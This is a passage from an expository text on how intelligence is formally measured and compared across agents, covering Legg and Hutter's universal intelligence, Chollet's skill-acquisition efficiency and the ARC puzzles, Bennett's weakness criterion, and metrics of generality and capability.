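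The score does not depend on how an agent produces its behaviour. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of ready-made answers would be highly intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, although Wang would want to know where the answers came from. Legg and Hutter also disregard the resources an agent uses, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller.

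### How the choice of computer can reverse the order

The length of a program depends on its language, so measuring complexity requires choosing a *reference machine*, a universal computer (one that can run any program) whose language the programs are written in. The table shows how much this choice can matter. Its rewards and complexities are hypothetical, and it assumes that only three environments exist.

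| Environment | Learner's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward | Complexity on machine A | Complexity on machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 0.8 | 0 | 2 bits | 10 bits |
| Slide | 0.6 | 0 | 3 bits | 10 bits |
| Chess | 0 | 1 | 10 bits | 1 bit |

On machine A, the learner scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.275, while the specialist scores 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Machine B has a built-in command for chess but needs longer programs for everything else. On machine B, the learner scores (0.8 + 0.6) × 1/1,024, or about 0.001, and the specialist scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

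The choice of machine can matter here because the environments that dominate the score are only a few bits long. Computer scientists usually don't worry much about this choice, because any universal computer can run another's programs with a translator, so changing machines alters a complexity by at most the translator's length. In the example, no complexity changes by more than 9 bits. A 9-bit change would hardly matter for an object with a complexity of a million bits, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 512.

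*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that such reversals also occur outside toy examples. For any agent that a computer could run, one can design a reference machine on which that agent comes as close as one likes to the highest possible score. If the agent does nothing, for example, the machine can give a great deal of weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once it does something.

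The same trick works against AIXI, whose expectations also depend on a reference machine. If AIXI uses a machine rigged in favour of a bad strategy, it will follow that strategy as long as it expects at least a little reward. Its score, measured with an ordinary machine, can then be close to the lowest possible. Leike and Hutter titled this result "Some AIXIs are Stupid". In one of their examples, AIXI predicts only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing.

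A system that only predicts can start with a bad reference machine and make only a limited number of extra mistakes, because it sees the right answer each time. But an agent that expects disaster behind a door never opens it, so it never discovers its mistake. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to this lack of exploration. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, and that scores on Legg and Hutter's measure are subjective because they depend on the chosen reference machine.

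Dropping the weights does not help if every computable environment counts. With only the three tasks in the earlier table, a partial order could place one rat above a slower one. But Leike and Hutter proved that across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes everything else. The weights therefore determine the whole ranking, and any two agents that differ in their rewards can be ranked in either order, depending on the reference machine.

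### Replies to the objection

Legg and Hutter recognized this problem in 2007 and proposed using only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also thought that the choice among natural machines would have little effect on how their simple learners ranked. A language with a special command for chess does look less natural than one without it.

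It is difficult to define a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude much. Suppose an agent using a rigged machine abandons the favoured strategy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the rigged machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the favoured strategy, which is very short for a strategy such as "do nothing".

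Researchers could also agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", meaning a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same, and holds that the exact choice then matters little for its results about prediction. Agreement would make scores comparable between laboratories. But a different reference machine can change which agent ranks as more intelligent, whereas a different unit of length doesn't change which of two people is taller.

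*Realism about the external world* (2026) sets a stricter standard in its theory of prediction, keeping only results that hold for every universal machine. That standard would leave no rankings of agents, because for any comparison between agents, some universal machine reverses it. Averaging over all the machines still requires a choice, because the average needs weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proved that a mixture of the predictions of all universal machines is equivalent to the predictions of a single universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

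*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. Preferring the simplest explanation may be a good rule for an agent, but it does not follow that success in simple environments should count most when we rank agents.

Universal intelligence therefore ranks agents only once somebody has chosen the weights, as with the earlier weighted averages of chess, maze and playground scores. Using a simple reference machine to choose them is less arbitrary than relying on personal taste, and it does not favour humans, but Leike and Hutter's results show that mathematics alone cannot determine the weights.

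### Turning the measure into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the formula has infinitely many terms and Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Hutter suggested testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) makes a similar suggestion.

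An earlier test, the C-test, already worked along these lines. José Hernández-Orallo developed it in the late 1990s, using a computer to generate letter series of known complexity. In one of the easier series, a, d, g, j, the next letter is m. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the format for systems beyond human level, with language models as the reference. Legg and Hutter criticized the original mainly for being static, since the test-taker never has to explore or choose actions that change what happens next.

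In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed an interactive test for any system, biological or artificial, at any level of intelligence and any speed. They called it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. The test moves to more complex environments if the system does well and to simpler ones if it does badly.

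They did not want to simply draw environments according to Legg and Hutter's weights. They estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, leaving 5 per cent for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". A genius who was bad at simple things would therefore get a low score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 determine almost the entire score.

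The computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested leaving out all environments below some minimum complexity, which would also make the choice of reference machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that there is no clear way to set the minimum, and that a test without simple environments would be useless for systems of low intelligence. They preferred to give complex environments more influence and remove uninformative ones, such as those that always give the same reward. They also required environments to be balanced, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

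Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and used each program as an environment. The sampling itself weights the environments, because a random process is more likely to produce any particular short program than any particular long one. An agent's score, which they called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over the sample. They ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would score zero.

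They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the order that Legg and Veness had expected. The random agent came last, followed by one that tracked the average reward of each action but ignored its observations. Three versions of a standard learning method came next, and MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that a computer can run, came first. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI ranked lower because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. The ranking therefore depended on the time horizon, which Legg and Hutter had removed from the formula.

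Trivial environments made up less of the sample than might be expected. Just under 40 per cent of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and once programs reached about 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to the researchers. But a long program can produce simple behaviour, so program length may overstate the environments' complexity.

Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols the reference machine used and the order in which it reported observations and rewards, and the results were qualitatively the same. This is some evidence that the ranking does not depend on small details, but all the variants were versions of BF. Legg and Veness expected a bigger change of machine to matter. For example, a language built around lists would favour agents good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents good at logic. They also considered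 a machine that resembled the real world, so that each challenge counted in proportion to how often it arises there. Such a test would be more relevant to life on Earth, but somebody would have to build the simulation and decide whose life it represented.

### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested Legg and Hutter's remark about humans. They used a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's proposal to compare 20 people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

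Each person did seven exercises, and Q-learning did the same ones. Each exercise took place on three to nine connected cells and lasted 20 to 80 moves. Two computer-controlled characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in repeating patterns, leaving positive and negative rewards behind them. The player could see everything on the screen but had to work out which character was which and how they moved. To avoid giving people an advantage, the researchers drew the characters as neutral symbols and did not, for instance, mark Evil with a skull and crossbones. The score was the average reward per move, on a scale from −1 to 1.

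| | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 |
| People | 0.237 | 0.150 |

The difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant, overall or for any number of cells. Twenty people are too few to show that the two were equally good, but the result makes a large human lead on this test unlikely. Both did worse when the movement patterns were more complex, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26).

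Q-learning had some help from the researchers, who chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each, with 10,000 moves per session. That makes about four billion moves of preparation, compared with the 350 moves each person made in the whole test. People also had decades of experience and could carry over what they learned from one exercise to the next, but the exercises gave them little chance to use either advantage.

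Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded the test was probably not general enough. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they thought its tie with humans could not reflect the real difference. They admitted that they had greatly simplified the environments. For example, Good and Evil never reacted to the player. But they thought the weights were the deeper problem, because the weights favour very simple patterns and leave almost no room for rich interaction. They wanted environments in which players could build on earlier knowledge, deal with others and respond to changes. They were not sure that a longer or harder version of the same test would help people, who had found some of the most complex patterns very difficult.

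Legg and Veness similarly suspected that the tie arose because the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Chen questions more generally whether people and machines can be compared by their rewards, because a program pursues only the score, whereas a person may care more about enjoying the game. In this experiment, the reward people received for a good move was a picture of an arrow in a green circle.

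These are good reasons not to conclude that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. The tie itself is a weaker argument against the test. Legg and Hutter had said that people might not do well compared with some learning algorithms, so their definition allows a tie. If we reject a test because people didn't win, we are using humans as the standard after all. The complaint about the environments would hold even if people had won, because a test in which nothing reacts to the player leaves out much of what intelligence is for.

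## Efficiency in acquiring new skills

Legg and Hutter's measure counts only success, so it ignores how much more preparation Q-learning needed than the people it tied with. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the priors and experience it uses.

His point about chess programs holds for any task. Developers can raise a program's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge or adding training data. With enough data, even a lookup table that returns the stored answer to the most similar past case could perform superbly. Its skill would reflect how much data its developers gave it, and it would fail when a situation differed from everything stored in it.

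Wang's rate of learning does not solve this problem, because it divides the gain in skill by time. In the earlier ten-session example, the classifier gained 10 points a session during its training, while the learner gained 3. Suppose the classifier saw 1,000 examples in each session and the learner saw 30. The classifier then gained 0.01 points per example and the learner gained 0.1, so the learner ranks first by gain per example even while the classifier is still training.

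### The formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to the learning system rather than to the *skill program* it writes, which is a set of instructions for doing a task. During training, the system observes the task, receives feedback and writes the program. During evaluation, the program faces new situations and the system can no longer revise it. Skill is the program's score in this evaluation.

Anyone using the definition first has to choose a *scope*, meaning a set of tasks and a weight for how much each one matters. For each task, the *solution* is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill in evaluation. Chollet measures its length in bits by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter do for environments, and defines three fractions:

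generalisation difficulty = bits still missing after training / bits in the solution

priors = bits the system has at the start / bits in the solution

experience = relevant new bits received in training / bits in the solution

The missing bits are the information needed to turn the shortest program that does as well as possible in training into the solution. Suppose a system learns to pick out heavy parcels, and every heavy parcel in training is red. The shortest program that fits the training may pick red parcels. The difficulty is then zero if all the heavy parcels in evaluation are also red, but high if some are blue, because the program would miss them.

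Priors are the part of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the information about the solution that the training data provides and the system doesn't yet know. Random noise and information the system has already learned add nothing, but information it failed to learn counts again each time it appears.

For a single task and a single course of training, the score is

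skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the possible courses of training, according to their probability, and over the tasks in the scope, according to their weights.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5. The table gives priors and experience in plain units to keep the arithmetic simple.

| System | Priors | Experience | Calculation | Score |
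|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 40 | 0.5 / 50 | 0.01 |
| Slow learner | 10 | 490 | 0.5 / 500 | 0.001 |

A test of skill would rank the two equally, but the fast learner is ten times as efficient. The actual formula expresses priors and experience as fractions of the solution's length. If the solution is 50 bits long and each unit is one bit, the fast learner has priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.8, and scores 0.5. The slow learner has priors of 0.2 and experience of 9.8, and scores 0.05, so the ratio is still ten to one. Both lacked the same 40 bits at the start, but the slow learner received 490 relevant bits before it had learned them, as if each bit had to be presented about twelve times.

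The formula has two less obvious consequences. Chollet reduces a task's difficulty by what the system's starting state already supplies, so a system with the whole solution built in faces no difficulty and scores zero. A task also gets no credit if the simplest rule that fits the training examples is the right one. Continuing 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 scores zero, although Legg and Hutter give such simple patterns the most weight. Chollet accepts this result because he holds that intelligence means preparing for situations that differ from past ones, which takes more than fitting a curve to known data.

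### What the formula leaves out

The only resource the formula counts is information, in the form of priors and experience. The two learners' scores would stay the same even if the fast learner needed a year and a power station to learn what the slow learner learned in a minute on a laptop. Chollet suggests that the formula could be extended to count the computation used in learning or in running the skill program, the time before a usable program is ready, energy, and risk. Risk matters for an animal or a robot because trying to learn some things can kill or destroy it.

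Other researchers have since added some of these costs. *A Matter of Time* (2026) divides the gain in competence by the combined costs of data, energy, development and elapsed time, then multiplies the result by how well the system kept itself going while it learned. Joules and hours can't be added directly, so researchers must choose a baseline to divide each cost by and a weight for it, and fix both in advance. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides what a system learns by the energy it dissipates in learning. A system that has stopped learning scores zero, which the paper interprets as zero current efficiency, not zero intelligence. It separately measures what the system has already learned.

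### Why the comparison is with humans

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a scope by including every computable environment. Chollet thinks intelligence has no meaning without a scope, and he chooses the range of tasks that people can learn. That range is wide, but he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can take up many sports, but the human body can cope with only a tiny part of the conditions in the universe.

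The mind has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet attributes this to the brain's reliance on perception, which evolved for navigating on the ground.

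A fair comparison also requires similar priors. Developers can give a machine almost any starting knowledge, but nobody can remove the knowledge a person is born with. Chollet therefore wants tests of general intelligence to rely only on what all people share, and to state it explicitly so that developers can build it into their machines. He takes the list from research on *core knowledge* by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others:

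- Objects hold together, persist when out of sight and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
- Small collections can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, symmetries, and an inside and an outside.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), these priors are knowledge that people are born with or acquire early, typically before age four. They do not include language or facts learned at school. The formula counts what the priors contribute to a solution, but not the resources that went into evolving them.

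### The first ARC puzzles

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, objects might fall to the bottom. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

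The design tries to control each part of the formula. The puzzles require only core knowledge, which limits the useful priors. Each comes with about two to five examples, which limits experience. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers kept 100 puzzles secret so that developers could not prepare for them. If priors and experience really were equal, a higher score would mean greater efficiency.

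Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of his puzzles in 2019. He had not measured their generalisation difficulty or shown that scores on them predicted anything else. The puzzles might be too few and too similar, and they might not capture core knowledge well. The scoring also gave no partial credit.

Early results partly supported the design. Two people tried the secret puzzles and scored 97 and 98 per cent, whereas the best program in the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20 per cent. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers then made language models more than 10,000 times larger, but the best score had risen to only about 34 per cent by early 2024. Extra training data had improved performance on many other tasks, but it helped little here.

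Skill can also come from heavy computation. Between them, the teams in the 2020 competition solved 49 per cent of the secret puzzles, mostly by brute force, with programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent on a similar set at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle, and 88 per cent at about $20,000. Chollet's formula leaves out these costs. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that only 9 of 80 papers on the puzzles reported cost as well as performance. The cost has since fallen, and the same paper lists a later model, Gemini 3 Flash, that scored 84.7 per cent at 17 cents per puzzle.

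The limits on experience weakened too. The organisers reused the same 100 secret puzzles for four years and gave out about 10,000 scores, from each of which developers could learn a little about what worked. Training data probably weakened the limits more. When Chollet and colleagues tested the model Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as numbers, it referred to the numbers by the colours ARC assigns to them, although nobody had told it about ARC or its colours. They concluded that its training had included a lot of ARC data, but could not tell how much this had helped.

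A tiny program called CompressARC shows how much a ranking by efficiency could differ from a ranking by score. It trains from scratch on each puzzle alone, by looking for a short description of it, and solves 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The winning system in the 2024 competition, which was pretrained and then trained further on each puzzle's examples, scored 53.5 per cent. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, but if we take them at face value and assume the sets are equally difficult, the winning system was more efficient only if its priors and experience came to less than about 2.7 times CompressARC's. It had certainly seen far more data, but only relevant data counts, and nobody knows how much of it was relevant.

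CompressARC solves puzzles by looking for a short description of the examples. If that description leads to the right answer, the simplest rule that fits the examples may already be the solution, and by Chollet's formula such a puzzle has little generalisation difficulty. Although the puzzles are new to the test-taker, they may not be difficult in the formula's sense.

### Can anyone calculate it?

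In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds the mathematics unconvincing. The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable, and Gurevich adds that no program can even estimate it to within any fixed number of bits.

As a remedy, Legg and Hutter suggested a measure that also counts running time. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) notes that the C-test already used one, devised by Leonid Levin. But using Levin's measure in Chollet's formula would change the definition by adding computation time, which Chollet had left to the extensions.

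ARC avoids the problem by trying to hold priors and experience constant instead of calculating them. Gurevich agrees that Chollet's approach does not really depend on the formal theory, which can still serve as inspiration. That is a reasonable defence of the definition as a guide to designing tests, but it helps little in cases like CompressARC, where priors and experience differ and the ranking depends on how much they differ.

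### The choice of language

Like Legg and Hutter's score, Chollet's depends on the language used to measure complexity. Gurevich shows that changing the language can change generalisation difficulty from nearly 0 to nearly 1. If a solution is 100 bits long and 1 bit is missing after training, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the difficulty is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

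The damage is smaller than it looks when two systems attempt the same task. The length of the solution is the denominator of all three fractions, so it cancels out, and at a skill of 1 the score is simply the missing bits divided by the bits of priors and experience. Priors and experience are differences between two lengths, so the extra million bits drop out of them. If the missing bits are the same for both systems, the ratio between their scores does not change. Over several tasks, however, the order can reverse, as in this hypothetical example:

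| Task | Missing bits | System A's priors and experience | System B's priors and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to training | 1 | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Far from training | 100 | 100 bits | 50 bits |

In the original language, A averages 0.55 and B about 1.0. In the longer language, both tasks have about a million missing bits, so the task close to training counts as much as the other. A now averages about 55,000 and B about 15,000.

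Nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich accepts that people could agree on one with as little built in as possible. But the puzzles people use as tests tend to have short solutions, for which even modest differences between languages matter.

*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* makes a broader version of this objection, that complexity depends on how a body interprets information. In ARC, for example, people see a coloured picture in which a symmetrical shape stands out immediately, while the organisers have given language models the same grid as rows of numbers. The formula does in principle account for human eyesight, as part of a person's priors, but the size of that adjustment again depends on a choice of language, and an ARC score does not include it.

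### A human range of tasks

A measure of intelligence limited to human abilities gives no credit for abilities that people lack. If it leaves out tracking by scent, a rat that learns a scent maze faster than any child scores no higher for it. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction and say that many useful tasks are beyond people.

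The formula does not require a human scope. Someone interested in rats could choose tasks that rats can learn and list the priors that rats share. The score would then measure how efficiently a system learns those tasks, and it would not be directly comparable to a score from the human range. Chollet's choice of a human scope makes sense for finding out how close machines are to learning what people can learn. It cannot show that people are the most intelligent systems overall, because it leaves out whatever people cannot learn.

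When Gurevich asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, for an opinion, Valiant raised a different doubt. He asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model describes, since intelligence in the everyday sense is too broad for any single model. One possible answer is that some people and machines consistently need less information than others to learn many unrelated things. Researchers could test whether efficiency on one set of tasks predicts efficiency on another, much as Spearman compared people's results across mental tests.

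## Comparison without a single score

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both produce a single number, but someone must first choose a language for measuring complexity. Other researchers have tried to compare systems without placing them all on one scale. Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University compares the sets of tasks that systems complete. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence fits on a single scale, and José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues use two numbers.

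### Software, body and judge

Bennett, who wrote *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of language. People talk about how intelligent a program is, but a program does nothing until hardware runs it, and the resulting behaviour succeeds or fails only in some environment. Bennett writes success as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, including any person who judges the result.

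Suppose a chess program wins most of its games on a fast computer. On a slow computer, the same program runs out of time and loses, because f₂ has changed. If its owner now wants it to keep a six-year-old interested in chess, winning every game in twelve moves becomes a failure, because f₃ has changed. The software is the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from f₁ alone whether it will succeed.

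Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, calls the mistake of judging software in isolation *computational dualism*. René Descartes believed the mind and the body were different substances that interacted through the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain. Bennett thinks AI researchers have kept this picture and replaced the gland with a computer. The main example is AIXI, which is the most intelligent agent only if we score it with the reference machine it uses.

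The argument is sound against claims about bare software but weaker against Legg and Hutter. They score an agent's behaviour, which already depends on both its program and its hardware, and they use the reference machine to weight environments, not to run the agent. Even so, the argument shows that we should compare whole systems, each with a particular body and a particular standard of success.

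Bennett's alternative draws on *enactivism*, the view that thinking is something an organism does with its body and surroundings. Someone who does long division on paper, for example, is thinking partly with the paper. Body, environment and goals together make up a *task*. Under Bennett's rule, the more adaptable of two systems is the one that can complete all of the other's tasks and more. Because a task includes the body and environment, the rule compares whole systems rather than programs alone.

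The rule does not mention resources, but a task can include a limit on them. A rat that needs five visits to learn where the food is can complete both "learn this maze within five visits" and "learn it within twenty". A rat that needs twelve visits can complete only the second task, so the faster learner ranks higher. Limits on energy work the same way.

### Committing to no more than the task requires

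We cannot tell from the tasks a system has completed how it will do on new ones, because several rules may fit everything it has seen and still give different answers in the next case. AIXI would favour the simpler rules. Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, proposes choosing the one that rules out the least.

Bennett starts with a *vocabulary*, a finite set of facts that a particular body can express. A rule is a combination of these facts, and its *weakness* is the number of possible outcomes compatible with it. Bennett advises choosing the weakest rule that still gives the right answers in the known cases. A weak rule need not be simple, since a long and complicated statement may rule out nothing. A short statement can also be very strong, as "All things are blue crabs" is, because it rules out almost everything.

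One of Bennett's examples has six possible outcomes and two rules that are both correct in every known situation. One rule requires the fact *z*, which holds in two of the six outcomes. The other requires both *j* and *k*, which hold together in four. A learner that prefers short rules chooses *z*, and a learner that prefers weak rules chooses "*j* and *k*".

The same example illustrates Bennett's proof. Three of the six outcomes belong to situations the learner has not met. Any combination of these three could be correct, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities that Bennett assumes are equally likely. The rule *z* allows none of the three outcomes, so it covers only the possibility that none is correct. The rule "*j* and *k*" allows two of them and covers 2² = 4 possibilities. Its chance of carrying over to the new situations is therefore 4/8, compared with 1/8 for *z*. Each extra outcome that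 a rule allows in the new situations doubles this chance.

A critic would question the assumption that all tasks are equally likely. Bennett defends it by arguing that any other assumption would mean the environment favors some goals over others. But the tasks that animals and machines face are not a random sample of all possible tasks, and giving every task equal weight is still a choice about how to weight them. Bennett accepts that another criterion may do better on a hand-picked set of tasks.

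Bennett also compared the two preferences in an experiment on binary arithmetic. Each example was a string of eight zeros and ones, four for the input and four for the answer, so there were 16 correct strings. Bennett gave a program some of these strings, and it computed the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted them. It then used each rule to fill in a missing digit in all 16 strings. A rule succeeded only if it produced exactly the 16 correct strings, so a rule that also allowed wrong answers failed. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each number of examples.

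| Examples seen | Addition, weakest rule | Addition, shortest rule | Multiplication, weakest rule | Multiplication, shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rules succeeded at between 1.1 and 5 times the rate of the shortest ones. Bennett's later papers call this an improvement of 110 to 500 per cent, but those figures give one success rate as a percentage of the other. The improvement was between 10 and 400 per cent. The largest figure comes from comparing success rates of 5 per cent and 1 per cent. With six examples of addition, there was no clear difference. With 10 or 14 examples, the weakest rules succeeded two to three times as often. This is good evidence that the shortest rule is not always the best choice, although the problems were tiny. The paper leaves the use of weakness in neural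 networks to future research.

Weakness depends on the vocabulary, much as complexity depends on the language. Bennett intends this, because a change of senses or limbs should change what a system can learn. But we therefore cannot directly compare a rat's count with a chess computer's. To compare bodies, Bennett expresses the same task in each body's vocabulary and asks how weak a correct rule can be in each.

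This also implies an upper limit on intelligence. A system would reach it by combining the best possible vocabulary for a task with the weakest correct rule. No finite body could have that vocabulary, and Bennett concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". The proof does not fully support that conclusion, because it shows only that a limit exists, and the limit could be far above anything a human can do.

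### Delegating control

Bennett (2024) argues in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* that biological systems are more intelligent, if intelligence means adapting with few examples and little energy. The paper attributes this to *delegation*, which is how far down a system the ability to adapt extends. An AI model runs on a software library, which runs on a platform for programming chips, which runs on a chip. In most AI systems, only the model learns, and the layers below it stay as engineers made them. In an animal, the organs and cells also adapt.

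Under the Law of the Stack, which Bennett proved, the number of options a layer leaves open limits what the next layer can do, so tight control at the bottom restricts every layer above it. If the lower layer leaves *n* options open, the next layer has a vocabulary of at most *n* facts, from which it can form at most 2ⁿ combinations. Three options allow at most 8 combinations, and ten allow at most 1,024.

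Bennett illustrates the benefits of delegation with a swarm of drones. If one drone plans for all the others, the swarm fails when that drone crashes, whereas drones that negotiate with their neighbours can carry on. Armies that practise "mission command" similarly let the units closest to the action depart from detailed orders. If control from above becomes too tight, there may be no policy that suits every part, and some parts may start pursuing their own goals, which Bennett compares to cancer. Bennett uses these examples to build intuition, not as empirical proof.

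The theorem sets an upper limit on how well a system can adapt, but it does not show that living systems adapt better. For a computer with billions of memory cells, that limit is astronomically high, so something else may be holding AI back. Bennett proposes testing the idea by letting different layers adapt and measuring the effect. His paper also limits its claim to AI systems in use today and treats delegation as a matter of degree. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the flexibility of living things as "largely unparalleled in current AI systems", though it offers this as a theoretical perspective, not a measurement.

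### Strange intelligence

Forecasts of AI often assume that it will progress from narrow programs to human level and then to superintelligence. Predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially also assume a scale on which to measure it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject such a scale. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become like us before it surpasses us may be caught off guard.

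Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think there is no principled way to add up the results across tasks. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56 on "Model X", but a "Model Y" that is about as plausible could give a very different result. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the same difficulty about "human-level" intelligence, since there is no standard set of tasks and no agreed way to combine abilities.

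One proposal is to describe minds by how much they resemble ours. An intelligence is *familiar* to the extent that it thinks as we do, and *strange* to the extent that it does not. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, but octopuses, like us, still have to find food and mates. AI is stranger than either, because it has no such needs and its architecture is very different from a brain. A strange system may be very good or very bad at any particular task, because strangeness does not measure ability. Strangeness is explicitly defined relative to people, so anyone using the term should say which people they mean.

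Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that nobody notices, yet an image-recognition program will label it as something completely different. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people cannot see, although some critics had concluded that the programs had not really learned anything about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mislabeling to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. In their view, one bizarre mistake does not show that an AI system is unintelligent.

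There is good evidence that AI systems have uneven abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these abilities "jagged" because they vary widely between tasks. But uneven abilities do not make every ranking arbitrary. If one system is better than another at everything, it will rank as more intelligent under both Model X and Model Y. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest for systems with very different strengths.

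### Generality and capability

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates two properties that the term "general intelligence" combines. *Capability* is the level of difficulty a system can reach. *Generality* is how consistently it solves the tasks up to that level. An assistant that can handle any simple request but nothing harder has high generality and low capability. A specialist has high capability but low generality if it solves very hard problems of one kind and fails at easy ones of other kinds.

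To measure both, they plot a system's success rate ψ(h) at each level of difficulty h, and then calculate:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve. If a system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. A normalised version of generality runs from −1, for a system that solves only the hardest tasks, to 1, for one that solves all the easiest. It is 0 for a system whose success is unrelated to difficulty.

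An average score cannot show this distinction. In one of their examples, two systems both average 62.5 per cent. One solves the easy problems and fails most of the hard ones, while the other fails every problem in one subject, even the easy ones. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) adds that such an average cannot predict performance when the mix of easy and hard tasks changes.

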